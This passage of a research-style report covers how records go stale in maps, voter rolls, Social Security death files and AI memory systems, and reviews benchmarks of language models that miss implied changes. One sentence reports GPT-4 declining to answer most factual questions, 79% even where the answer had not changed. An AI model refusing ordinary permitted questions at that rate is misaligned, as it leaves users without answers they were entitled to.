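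For shops and other retail venues in New York, the model had a precision and recall of 82%. Adding data on taxi trips only slightly raised the chance that it ranked a surviving venue above a closing one, from 0.89 to 0.92 in New York and from 0.82 to 0.86 in Singapore.

Half the venues in the test had closed, compared with 8.5% of all established venues in New York. At the 8.5% rate, the same model would have a precision of about 30%, so about 70% of its predicted closures would be wrong.

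D'Silva and colleagues had no list of real closures, so they counted a venue as closed if it averaged less than one check-in a month from July to December and less than a quarter of its earlier average. To test this definition, they looked for reviews and photographs that users posted up to May 2018. About 30% of the "closed" restaurants in New York and half of those in Singapore were still getting posts more than two years later, so many had probably never closed. By the same definition, 24% of Singapore's established venues closed in six months, compared with 3% of London's, but this may be because people in Singapore were giving up the app.

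D'Silva and colleagues used few check-ins to define closure, which may also explain why the model's best single predictor was how evenly a venue's check-ins were spread over the day. A restaurant with only three check-ins can have them in at most three different hours, so an uneven spread is partly a sign of few check-ins. The researchers conclude from the predictor that places with customers at all hours are more likely to survive.

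This forecast uses only clues from before July, so even with perfect labels it could not detect which restaurants have closed since. Like a survival curve, it can still help decide where to send a checker in December.

Some closures are temporary. *Business closures and (re)openings in real-time using Google Places* (Duprey, Rigobon and colleagues, 2021) tracked Canadian businesses through the pandemic using the data behind Google Maps. More than half of the food and retail businesses that closed temporarily during the April 2021 lockdown had reopened by the end of September. A program that deleted places after a few months without activity would have removed many of these reopened businesses.

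### Checking a map on foot

Neither Foursquare's announcement nor Overture's includes an error rate from independent visits to the places. The telephone survey of Manhattan restaurants by Dong and colleagues dates from 2009. A volunteer can check a small area in person by copying the map of a few streets, walking all of them, and comparing every listing with what is there.

alan_gr (2024), in *Mapping Local POIs Part 3*, describes doing this for OpenStreetMap in four neighbourhoods of Málaga, in Spain. The map showed 267 places in mid-August 2024. By late October, the mapper had checked them all.

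| Result | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No major change | 209 | 78% |
| Now a different kind of place | 28 | 10% |
| Now has a different name | 14 | 5% |
| Removed, usually because the premises were vacant | 16 | 6% |

Most of the changes had happened before the survey began, so the 22% is a backlog built up over years, not a two-month closure rate. A few were just better descriptions of places that had stayed the same.

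In the table, 42 of the 58 places that needed a major change had a new use or a new name, which gives a rough idea of how often a closed shop leaves a visible replacement. Baidu's researchers suggest looking for a new business at the old address, and a program that did this might have found most of those 42.

Missing places were a bigger problem than outdated ones. The mapper added 141 missing places, many of which had existed for years. Counting those, only 53% of the places in the area had been on the map and correct in August. Many of the additions were in side streets. The mapper had thought these streets were almost entirely residential, partly because the surveying was done at night, when small shops are closed.

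In the same check, three shops wrongly appeared to have gone because they had become gyms, which OpenStreetMap files under "leisure", a category the mapper had not included. One person's survey of one district can't provide an error rate for OpenStreetMap as a whole, but the same method would work on a random sample of streets and on any of the commercial maps.

### Voters who had not moved

Electoral registers go out of date, as maps do, because about 10% of Americans move each year and many do not tell election officials. There is more evidence on how often officials make mistakes than there is for maps. In *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025) describe a political dispute in which one side treats removals as disenfranchisement and the other complains of "dirty" lists.

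Many states get help from the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit that compares voter lists with driving-licence records, changes of postal address and other states' lists. ERIC's rules stop states from disclosing whom it has flagged, so researchers usually can't check its accuracy. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, found a way to check it in Wisconsin.

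In October 2017, ERIC flagged 341,855 Wisconsin voters as having possibly moved. The state sent each a postcard at the registered address, and 6,153 replied that they were still eligible there. Wisconsin removed the other 335,702 from its rolls. Some of them turned up to vote in February 2018. The state restored 12,133 registrations because of doubts about the data, and printed separate poll books for most of the rest. Anyone listed in these books could sign to confirm their address and vote in the three remaining elections that year.

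Huber and colleagues collected poll books, which are public, from a random sample of wards, recorded 60,145 registration numbers and compared the state's voter files from before and after the elections. They estimate that 9,015 people across the state, or 3.5% of those in the books, voted at the address that ERIC had flagged. Allowing for people who had received a new registration number raises the estimate to about 4%.

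The true share of people who had not moved is higher, because those who didn't vote left no evidence of where they lived. Among the flagged people who voted, about 9% did so at their old address. Huber and colleagues consider this a likely upper limit on the true share, provided that ERIC was no more likely to make mistakes about non-voters than about voters. Neither figure includes the 12,133 people whom the state had already restored.

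In the published numbers, about 27,300 flagged voters had apparently not moved, counting those who replied to the postcard, those the state restored and those who voted at the flagged address. Only 23% of them had returned the card. On these figures, at least 8.0% of all flagged voters had not moved, compared with at least 6.3% of those who did not reply. The lack of a reply therefore added very little evidence that someone had moved.

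The post office returned 83,743 of the unanswered cards as undeliverable, which suggests that those people were no longer at the address. The other 251,959 never came back. Wisconsin treated both groups alike, but Huber and colleagues recommend separating them.

Mistakes were more common for minority voters. Huber and colleagues estimated the probability that each person belonged to a given racial or ethnic group. About 6.5% of minority registrants in the poll books voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white registrants. Differences in turnout do not explain the gap. Among those who voted, more than 21% of Black voters, more than 17% of Hispanic voters and about 10% of white voters did so at the flagged address. A flag was therefore weaker evidence of a move for Black voters than for white voters. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third.

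People in flats and large households were slightly less likely to vote at a flagged address. Huber and colleagues had expected these homes to cause the problem, because addresses with unit numbers are easy to mismatch and relatives with similar names are easy to confuse. They now suspect that frequent moves are the cause, but had no data on earlier moves to test this. If someone leaves an address and later returns, a program has to determine which record is the latest, and time decay in record matching only partly solves this.

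The study measures wrong flags much better than missed moves. Of the 284,450 registrants who voted at a new address in 2018, about 68,400 (24%) were in the special poll books. Many of the others probably moved after ERIC made its list, so ERIC likely caught well over 24% of the earlier moves. Huber and colleagues note that most of the flagged people had moved, and they do not want states to stop using ERIC.

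### Deaths that nobody recorded

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps a file, the Numident, of everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) found 18.9 million people in the file who were born in 1920 or earlier and had no recorded death, although the Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or older were living in the United States.

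In this case, elapsed time is enough to identify individual stale records because people, unlike businesses, have a limited lifespan. Of these people, 13.3 million would have been older than the oldest person known to be alive. Most had probably died decades ago, before electronic reporting. SSA had evidence of death elsewhere in its files for 2.5 million of them. One man, born in 1895, died in 1956, and the agency paid his widow a survivor's benefit until 1973 without entering his death in the Numident.

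About 44,000 of the 18.9 million people with missing death dates were receiving SSA payments, so the missing dates did not show that SSA was paying millions of dead people. The 44,000 equaled roughly half the estimated number of living centenarians, and the auditors did not report how many of them were alive. According to City Desk's *When government thinks you're dead, it upends lives* (2025), Elon Musk repeatedly claimed that as many as 20 million people over 100 were receiving benefits. Fortune's *Social Security chief contradicts Trump claims dead people getting payouts* (2025) cites another audit, which found that less than 1% of the $8.6 trillion SSA paid out from 2015 to 2022 was improper and that most of the errors were overpayments to living people.

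The inspector general was more concerned about misuse of the numbers. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals used 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older to report $8.5 billion in earnings. One number appeared on 405 wage reports.

A very old birth date can also be a mistake. The Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Have Social Security Numbers for 6.5 Million 112 Year Olds* quotes a 2015 audit of 266 people who were receiving payments and whose recorded age was at least 112. Only 13 were likely to be that old. The records of the other 253 had discrepancies indicating that they were younger. A rule that presumed death from recorded age would have stopped payments to all 266.

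The inspector general recommended that the US Social Security Administration (SSA) add the missing deaths to its records. SSA refused, arguing that the work would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million, do little for its own programmes and risk marking living people as dead. It suggested that other users of the data could presume death from age. The auditors replied that those users might not have accurate birth dates, and saw little risk in presuming the death of someone born in the 1800s who had not worked or received a payment for fifty years.

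NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed ‘Major Cleanup’ of Social Security Records* reports that in 2025 DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, said the Social Security Administration had marked as dead 12.3 million people listed as 120 or older. The agency left harder cases, such as people with two birth dates on record, for later.

### Comparing death records with payments

The Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General looks for dead people who are still receiving money by comparing SSA's payments with death records from other sources. *Match of Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Death Information* (2021) used 78.4 million deaths recorded in the files of the government's health insurance programmes. *Match of Treasury Death Information Against Social Security Administration Records* (2018) used deaths that the Treasury had learned of while handling other agencies'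 payments. The office has also used California's death records, and one of its audits covered Maryland and Michigan.

| Source of the deaths | People still receiving payments | Alive | Dead, or payments stopped | Unresolved (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 3,084 | 142 (5%) | 2,679 | 263 |
| California | 386 | 89 (23%) | 245 | 52 |
| Maryland and Michigan | 160 | 15 (9%) | 145 | 0 |
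| Treasury (sample of 50 from 621) | 50 | 21 (42%) | 12 | 17 |

The Treasury's file covered more than 200,000 people. If 42% of the 621 conflicts were its mistakes, the Treasury was wrong about about 260 people, or 0.13% of the file, though the comparison would miss mistakes about people outside Social Security. SSA had already recorded nearly all the true deaths, so errors made up a high share of the conflicts. A source can be right more than 99% of the time and still be wrong in almost half the cases where it disagrees with another good source. In eight of the 21 errors, the Treasury had entered a spouse's death under the survivor's number.

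The first row may also understate the number of living people. When SSA receives a report of this kind, staff telephone the person or the family. If they can't reach anyone, they send a letter, and after 45 days without a reply they treat the person as dead. As in Wisconsin, some people who don't reply are misclassified. But someone whose pension stops has a strong reason to get in touch, so fewer of these mistakes probably go unnoticed.

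SSA paid $125.2 million to the 2,679 people in that row after their deaths, or about $47,000 each. In 42 of the 50 cases the auditors examined, SSA had already received a report of the death. In 30 of the 42, its computers had apparently never sent the report to a local office. In the other 12, an employee had closed the alert without entering the death. One employee did this even after the auditors had supplied an obituary. Better detection would not have helped in these 42 cases, because SSA had not acted on the reports it already had.

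Staff also entered the wrong date for some deaths. In 21 cases they used 9 March 2020, the day the computer generated the alert. One beneficiary had died in July 2016, and recording the later date could have prevented SSA from trying to recover about $75,000. Kautz's rule similarly misdates the theft of the car, placing it just before the owner's return.

Another way to find missed deaths is to visit people. An SSA Office of the Inspector General report describes a project in which staff completed more than 9,000 face-to-face interviews in 2011 with people aged 102 or older. They found over $8.7 million in payments made after unreported deaths, or about $970 per interview. Unlike database comparisons, interviews can reveal deaths that no other agency has recorded.

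### Who pays for each error

Removing someone who is still there harms mainly that person or business. Keeping someone who has gone usually spreads the cost over many people.

| Record | Removing someone who is still there | Keeping someone who has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The shop loses customers | Customers waste journeys |
| Electoral register | The voter has to register again, or may be unable to vote | The public bears the risk that someone misuses the registration |
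| Social Security | The person loses income | Taxpayers fund the payments |

In October 2020, SSA paid about $96 billion to roughly 70 million people, an average of $1,370 each. A living person whose payments stop by mistake could lose that much every month. The $125.2 million paid after beneficiaries had died comes to a total of about $1.80 for each of the 70 million people.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) shares its death file with banks and credit bureaus, so a false death record spreads to other organisations. The Social Security Advisory Board lists closed bank accounts and refusals of credit or employment among the results. *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2026) reports that SSA found that 12,504 of the 5.6 million deaths it recorded in 2025 were wrong. The error rate was only 0.22%, but each person affected may have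 to prove to several institutions that they are alive.

The file's power also opens it to deliberate misuse. FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* reports that in June 2026 the head of SSA denied that the agency had carried out an alleged plan to list millions of living people as dead in order to enforce immigration law.

The costs determine how sure an official should be before removing a record. If *A* is the harm of removing someone who is still there and *B* is the harm of keeping someone who has gone, removal does less expected harm when

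probability that the person has gone > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If wrongly removing a voter is nine times as harmful as keeping an outdated registration, removal is justified only when the probability that the voter has moved is above 90%. If it is twenty times as harmful, the threshold is 95%. At most 93.7% of the Wisconsin voters who did not return the postcard had moved, so removing them could be justified under the first assumption but not the second. Wisconsin's special poll books greatly reduced the harm of a wrongful removal, because a voter who was still at the address could sign and vote.

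People who are wrongly removed from a register can complain. Wisconsin learned of its mistakes when removed voters arrived at polling stations, and people wrongly listed as dead go to SSA offices to show that they are alive. But dead people can't report that their payments have continued, and a retired baker has little reason to tell a map service that the bakery has closed. An agency that judges its records by complaints will therefore hear about wrongful removals far more often than about outdated records.

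Complaints can help an agency find the cause of its errors, but only if staff write down what went wrong. The inspector general reviewed 175 cases in which SSA had recorded a living beneficiary as dead. In 78 of them, staff had not properly documented why the agency had added or removed the death record. As a result, SSA cannot tell which sources or procedures most often lead it to declare living people dead.

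## Tests of language models with outdated memories

An assistant built on a language model may keep notes about its users. Suppose a user says in March that they buy bread every Saturday at the bakery on Mill Street, and in October mentions that the café in the old bakery on Mill Street makes good coffee. The assistant saves a note each time. The second note implies that the bakery has closed, although nobody has said so.

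When the user asks where to buy bread this weekend, the assistant usually searches its notes instead of rereading every past conversation. A program compares the question's embedding with each note's and gives the model the notes closest in meaning to the question. The March note is about buying bread on Saturdays and the October note is about coffee, so the search ranks the outdated March note higher.

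Searching memory by similarity does not favor the newer of two equally relevant notes. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 facts from Wikidata that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The old and new versions were both in memory, and each question asked for the current one. The search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Reordering the two closest statements to put the newer one first brought the current version to the top for 92.5%.

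The older statement usually stayed in the text that the model read, where it could still make answers less accurate. Murshed compared two storage methods that put the same statement first for every question and differed only in what came after it. When the statements had no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed between the two methods by 30 percentage points for one model and 66 for another.

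Overwriting the old statement avoids this, but the program must first detect that both statements describe the same fact. Matching on a person's full name put the current version first for 97% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 17%. A program with a list of possible short forms reached 78%.

### Changes that nobody states

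*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice changes that a user implies but never states. Each of its 400 scenarios pairs an old statement with a newer one that undermines it. In half, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later asks how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball, without mentioning the bike.

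A language model wrote the scenarios, another rejected those that made the change too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. Chao and colleagues then buried the two statements in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

- A *direct* question asks whether the old state still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
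- A *false-premise* question assumes that it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An *open-ended* question mentions neither statement but depends on the change, such as a request for this week's commuting plan.

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. LightMem and CUPMem, listed in the table, are memory programs that both use GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

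| | Same attribute: direct | False premise | Open-ended | Knock-on: direct | False premise | Open-ended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
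| CUPMem | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models, recognised 92% of changes to the same attribute when asked directly, but when a question assumed the old state, it resisted that assumption only 30% of the time. It scored lower on knock-on effects for every kind of question.

The false-premise scores depend partly on interpretation. When a user asks for a maintenance plan because they ride every day, the request is also their most recent statement about their cycling. Accepting the premise could be reasonable if their injured leg has had time to heal. Some knock-on scenarios are also less certain than the marking implies. In one, a user who had got used to living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The user has probably moved, but might be on a long trip.

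Every scenario contains a change, so a program that declared every old memory out of date could do well on the direct questions. The test does not measure false alarms.

### Having the new evidence and not using it

Chao and colleagues examined where LightMem went wrong. For direct and false-premise questions, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but it ranked the old entry first in more than 84% of cases. Even when it retrieved the new evidence, it answered 56% of direct questions and 99% of false-premise questions incorrectly.

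LightMem can also correct an outdated entry earlier, when it stores a new observation. It retrieves the three most similar entries and checks whether any of them needs updating. The outdated entry was among the three in 60.5% of the 400 scenarios, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries, about 8 in total, as needing an update.

Other tests also found that models can retrieve a fact and then fail to use it. In the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the search returned the correct latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) acted on it in only 30 of them.

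In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the old fact. They gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one when the two conflict. One statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer in the test is Kyd.

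Poikarayil and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, on 74 questions. With each question, the models read the latest fact and three unrelated statements, and they answered every question correctly. When the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete answer.

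On a set of 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the retrieved text always included the latest fact.

Beaumarchais really did write the play, so a model could also have learned the "obsolete" answer in training. The experiment can't separate the effect of an older note from that of the model's prior knowledge. After a real change, such as a bakery's closure, the newer note would be the true one. Repeating the test with invented people and places would show how much of the drop remains.

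### Deciding when the new fact arrives

CUPMem, the remedy that Chao and colleagues propose, checks old entries as soon as new evidence comes in, before anyone asks a question:

1. It extracts possible changes from the latest conversation and assigns each to a category, such as health or location.
2. It collects old entries from that category and from others the change might affect, along with the entries most similar to the new evidence.
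3. A language model decides whether each old entry still holds, is stale, has a replacement or is now uncertain.
4. When a question arrives, the program answers from the entries that still hold, and blocks any premise that relies on one that doesn't.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through gains on direct and false-premise questions. On open-ended questions, it scored 32% for changes to the same attribute and 43% for knock-on effects, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with a broken leg correctly recorded, the system did not reliably avoid planning a commute by bicycle.

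Step 2 requires finding the entries that a change might affect. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method taken from truth maintenance systems, programs dating from the 1970s that record the reasons for each conclusion and withdraw it when a reason fails. Suppose an assistant notes that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concludes that the hotel suits a trip, and plans a booking based on that conclusion. If the hotel sells out, PACMI marks the note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification and the plan as historical. A note about a similar hotel stays active because nothing links it to the first note.

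In a test of 100 such cases with three questions each, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. When PACMI didn't follow the links, it made 11 errors, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Removing the check for false premises had a much larger effect, raising errors on false-premise questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. Each case had only six old memories, and the model could read five entries at a time, so its input usually included both the new fact and the affected notes even without following the links. Links might matter more in a memory with thousands of entries.

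Wang and colleagues also tested a program that rewrites old memories in place. It answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because rewriting erases the earlier information. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the assistant should stop suggesting restaurants in Sydney, but it still needs the old address to answer questions about where the user used to live.

The links in this test came from human annotation, and a working assistant would have to infer them from its notes. Even correct links can mark memories that are still accurate. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) counted 2,047 memories that descended from a corrected one in one set of tests, and at most 30% of them were stale. Following links would have missed another 55 stale memories, which were outside the recorded line of descent.

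### Results from newer models

The 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from May 2026. In August, Sun and He (2026) ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 for *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. The model read only extracts from the history and scored 39.5%, which rose to 73.6% when a second stage checked and corrected its draft answers.

The usual way to check a draft answer is to list its claims and compare each with the evidence. Sun and He found that this often fails on open-ended questions, because a draft can depend on an old fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may consist of places near Seattle without mentioning that the user lives there. GPT-5.5 identified the stale assumption behind 88% of answers to direct questions and 38% of answers to open-ended ones. Their program therefore also lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft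 fits each current value. Ordinary code confirms that the quoted evidence exists and that the new statement is later than the old one.

Sun and He also measured false alarms, which STALE leaves out. On a separate set of cases, the program caught 87.5% of real changes and wrongly corrected 7 of 237 answers where nothing had changed. At those rates, if 5% of an assistant's answers depended on a changed fact, about 61% of the program's corrections would be to answers that needed one. The program also asks the user to confirm facts it is unsure of, and if those questions count as alterations, it altered 80% of the answers that needed no change. A version that made only corrections altered 3% of those answers and scored 72.3% on STALE.

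*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the knock-on scenarios and recast them as an agent returning to a team whose work had moved on. Its program checks the agent's old memories against everything that happened in its absence. The program scored 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, against 70.3% for the best alternative, and 52.3% with Qwen3.5-122B, against 30.0%. On a smaller set of cases, also with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9% but used four times as many tokens. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when updates stated outright what they replaced.

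These percentages come from different procedures and can't be ranked against those in the May table, but they show that 55.2% is out of date as a measure of what a system can achieve. Labs have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

### Predicting how long a fact stays true

A model's knowledge also goes out of date after its training ends. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained small language models to predict how long a fact will stay true, using dated facts from Wikidata and phrases in news stories such as "a new 12 month contract". For facts asked about in real search queries, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for always predicting the average.

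They used the predictions to lower a model's confidence in old answers:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × probability that the fact outlasts the time since training

If a model is 90% confident that a shop is open, and such a shop has an 82% chance of staying open for the two years since training, the adjusted confidence is 0.90 × 0.82, or about 74%. Adkins and colleagues use lifetimes supplied by a model in a similar way for objects in photographs.

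Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions, 157 of which had new answers by 2021. The adjustment roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy for two models trained on answers from 2018. Using the predictions to search only when an answer had probably changed meant searching for 46% of questions. This gave 20.5% correct answers, slightly better than the 19.6% from searching every time.

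Zhang and Choi also tested GPT-4, which declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. If refusals had been used as warnings that an answer had changed, about 53% of the warnings would have been correct, compared with 49% if every question had been flagged.

Later researchers asked models directly whether, or how often, an answer changes. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested twelve models on whether a question's answer is stable or changeable, and found that a small classifier trained for the task did best. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, used twelve time classes, from "within an hour" to "never". The best of six openly available models chose the right class for 52% of questions, and the right class or a neighbouring one for 79%. The answers counted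 as correct came from a language model, and people agreed with 76% of them in a sample.

How quickly a fact changes can also depend on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change within hours during the Games and not at all between them. When Piryani and colleagues described two situations that called for different classes, the same model got both right only 14.8% of the time. Similarly, a model should expect a shop to close sooner if the window advertises a closing-down sale.

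The classifier in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, which uses a model's internal activity, can also rank answers for checking. Checking the top 20% would find 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% when ranking by how often each fact had changed before and 45% when ranking by the model's uncertainty.

The classifier therefore uses more than a fact's past rate of change. For the same question, it also nearly always produced a higher score for a model trained before a change than for one trained after it, possibly because the earlier model's training data described a long-serving coach who was likely to leave soon, while the later model's data described a coach who had just arrived.

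### Memories with no later clue

All the memory tests include evidence of the change. Chao and colleagues filtered the unrelated conversations so that the newer statement was the only clue. Without that statement, a system could have given the expected answer only by guessing.

The same applies if the user who buys bread on Mill Street never mentions the café, because the March note is then the only one about the bakery. CUPMem has no new evidence to trigger a check, PACMI has no change to pass along its links, and the program by Sun and He has no later statement to compare with the first. The assistant could search the web, but there may be no record of the change there either. It could also ask the user, who may not have been to the shop lately.

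A test for this case could remove the clue from half of the STALE scenarios and vary the time between the last conversation and the question. An assistant would lose marks for announcing a change without evidence, or for missing one when there was evidence. Testing whether its confidence fell at the right rate over time would require real facts with known outcomes. For example, researchers could visit a thousand shops that users had mentioned and check which were still open.

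Zhang and Choi's test comes closest to the problem in this report, because their models had to judge old answers without newer evidence. Zhang and Choi point out that a fact expected to last ten years may change after one, and that their method may then leave confidence in the old answer too high.
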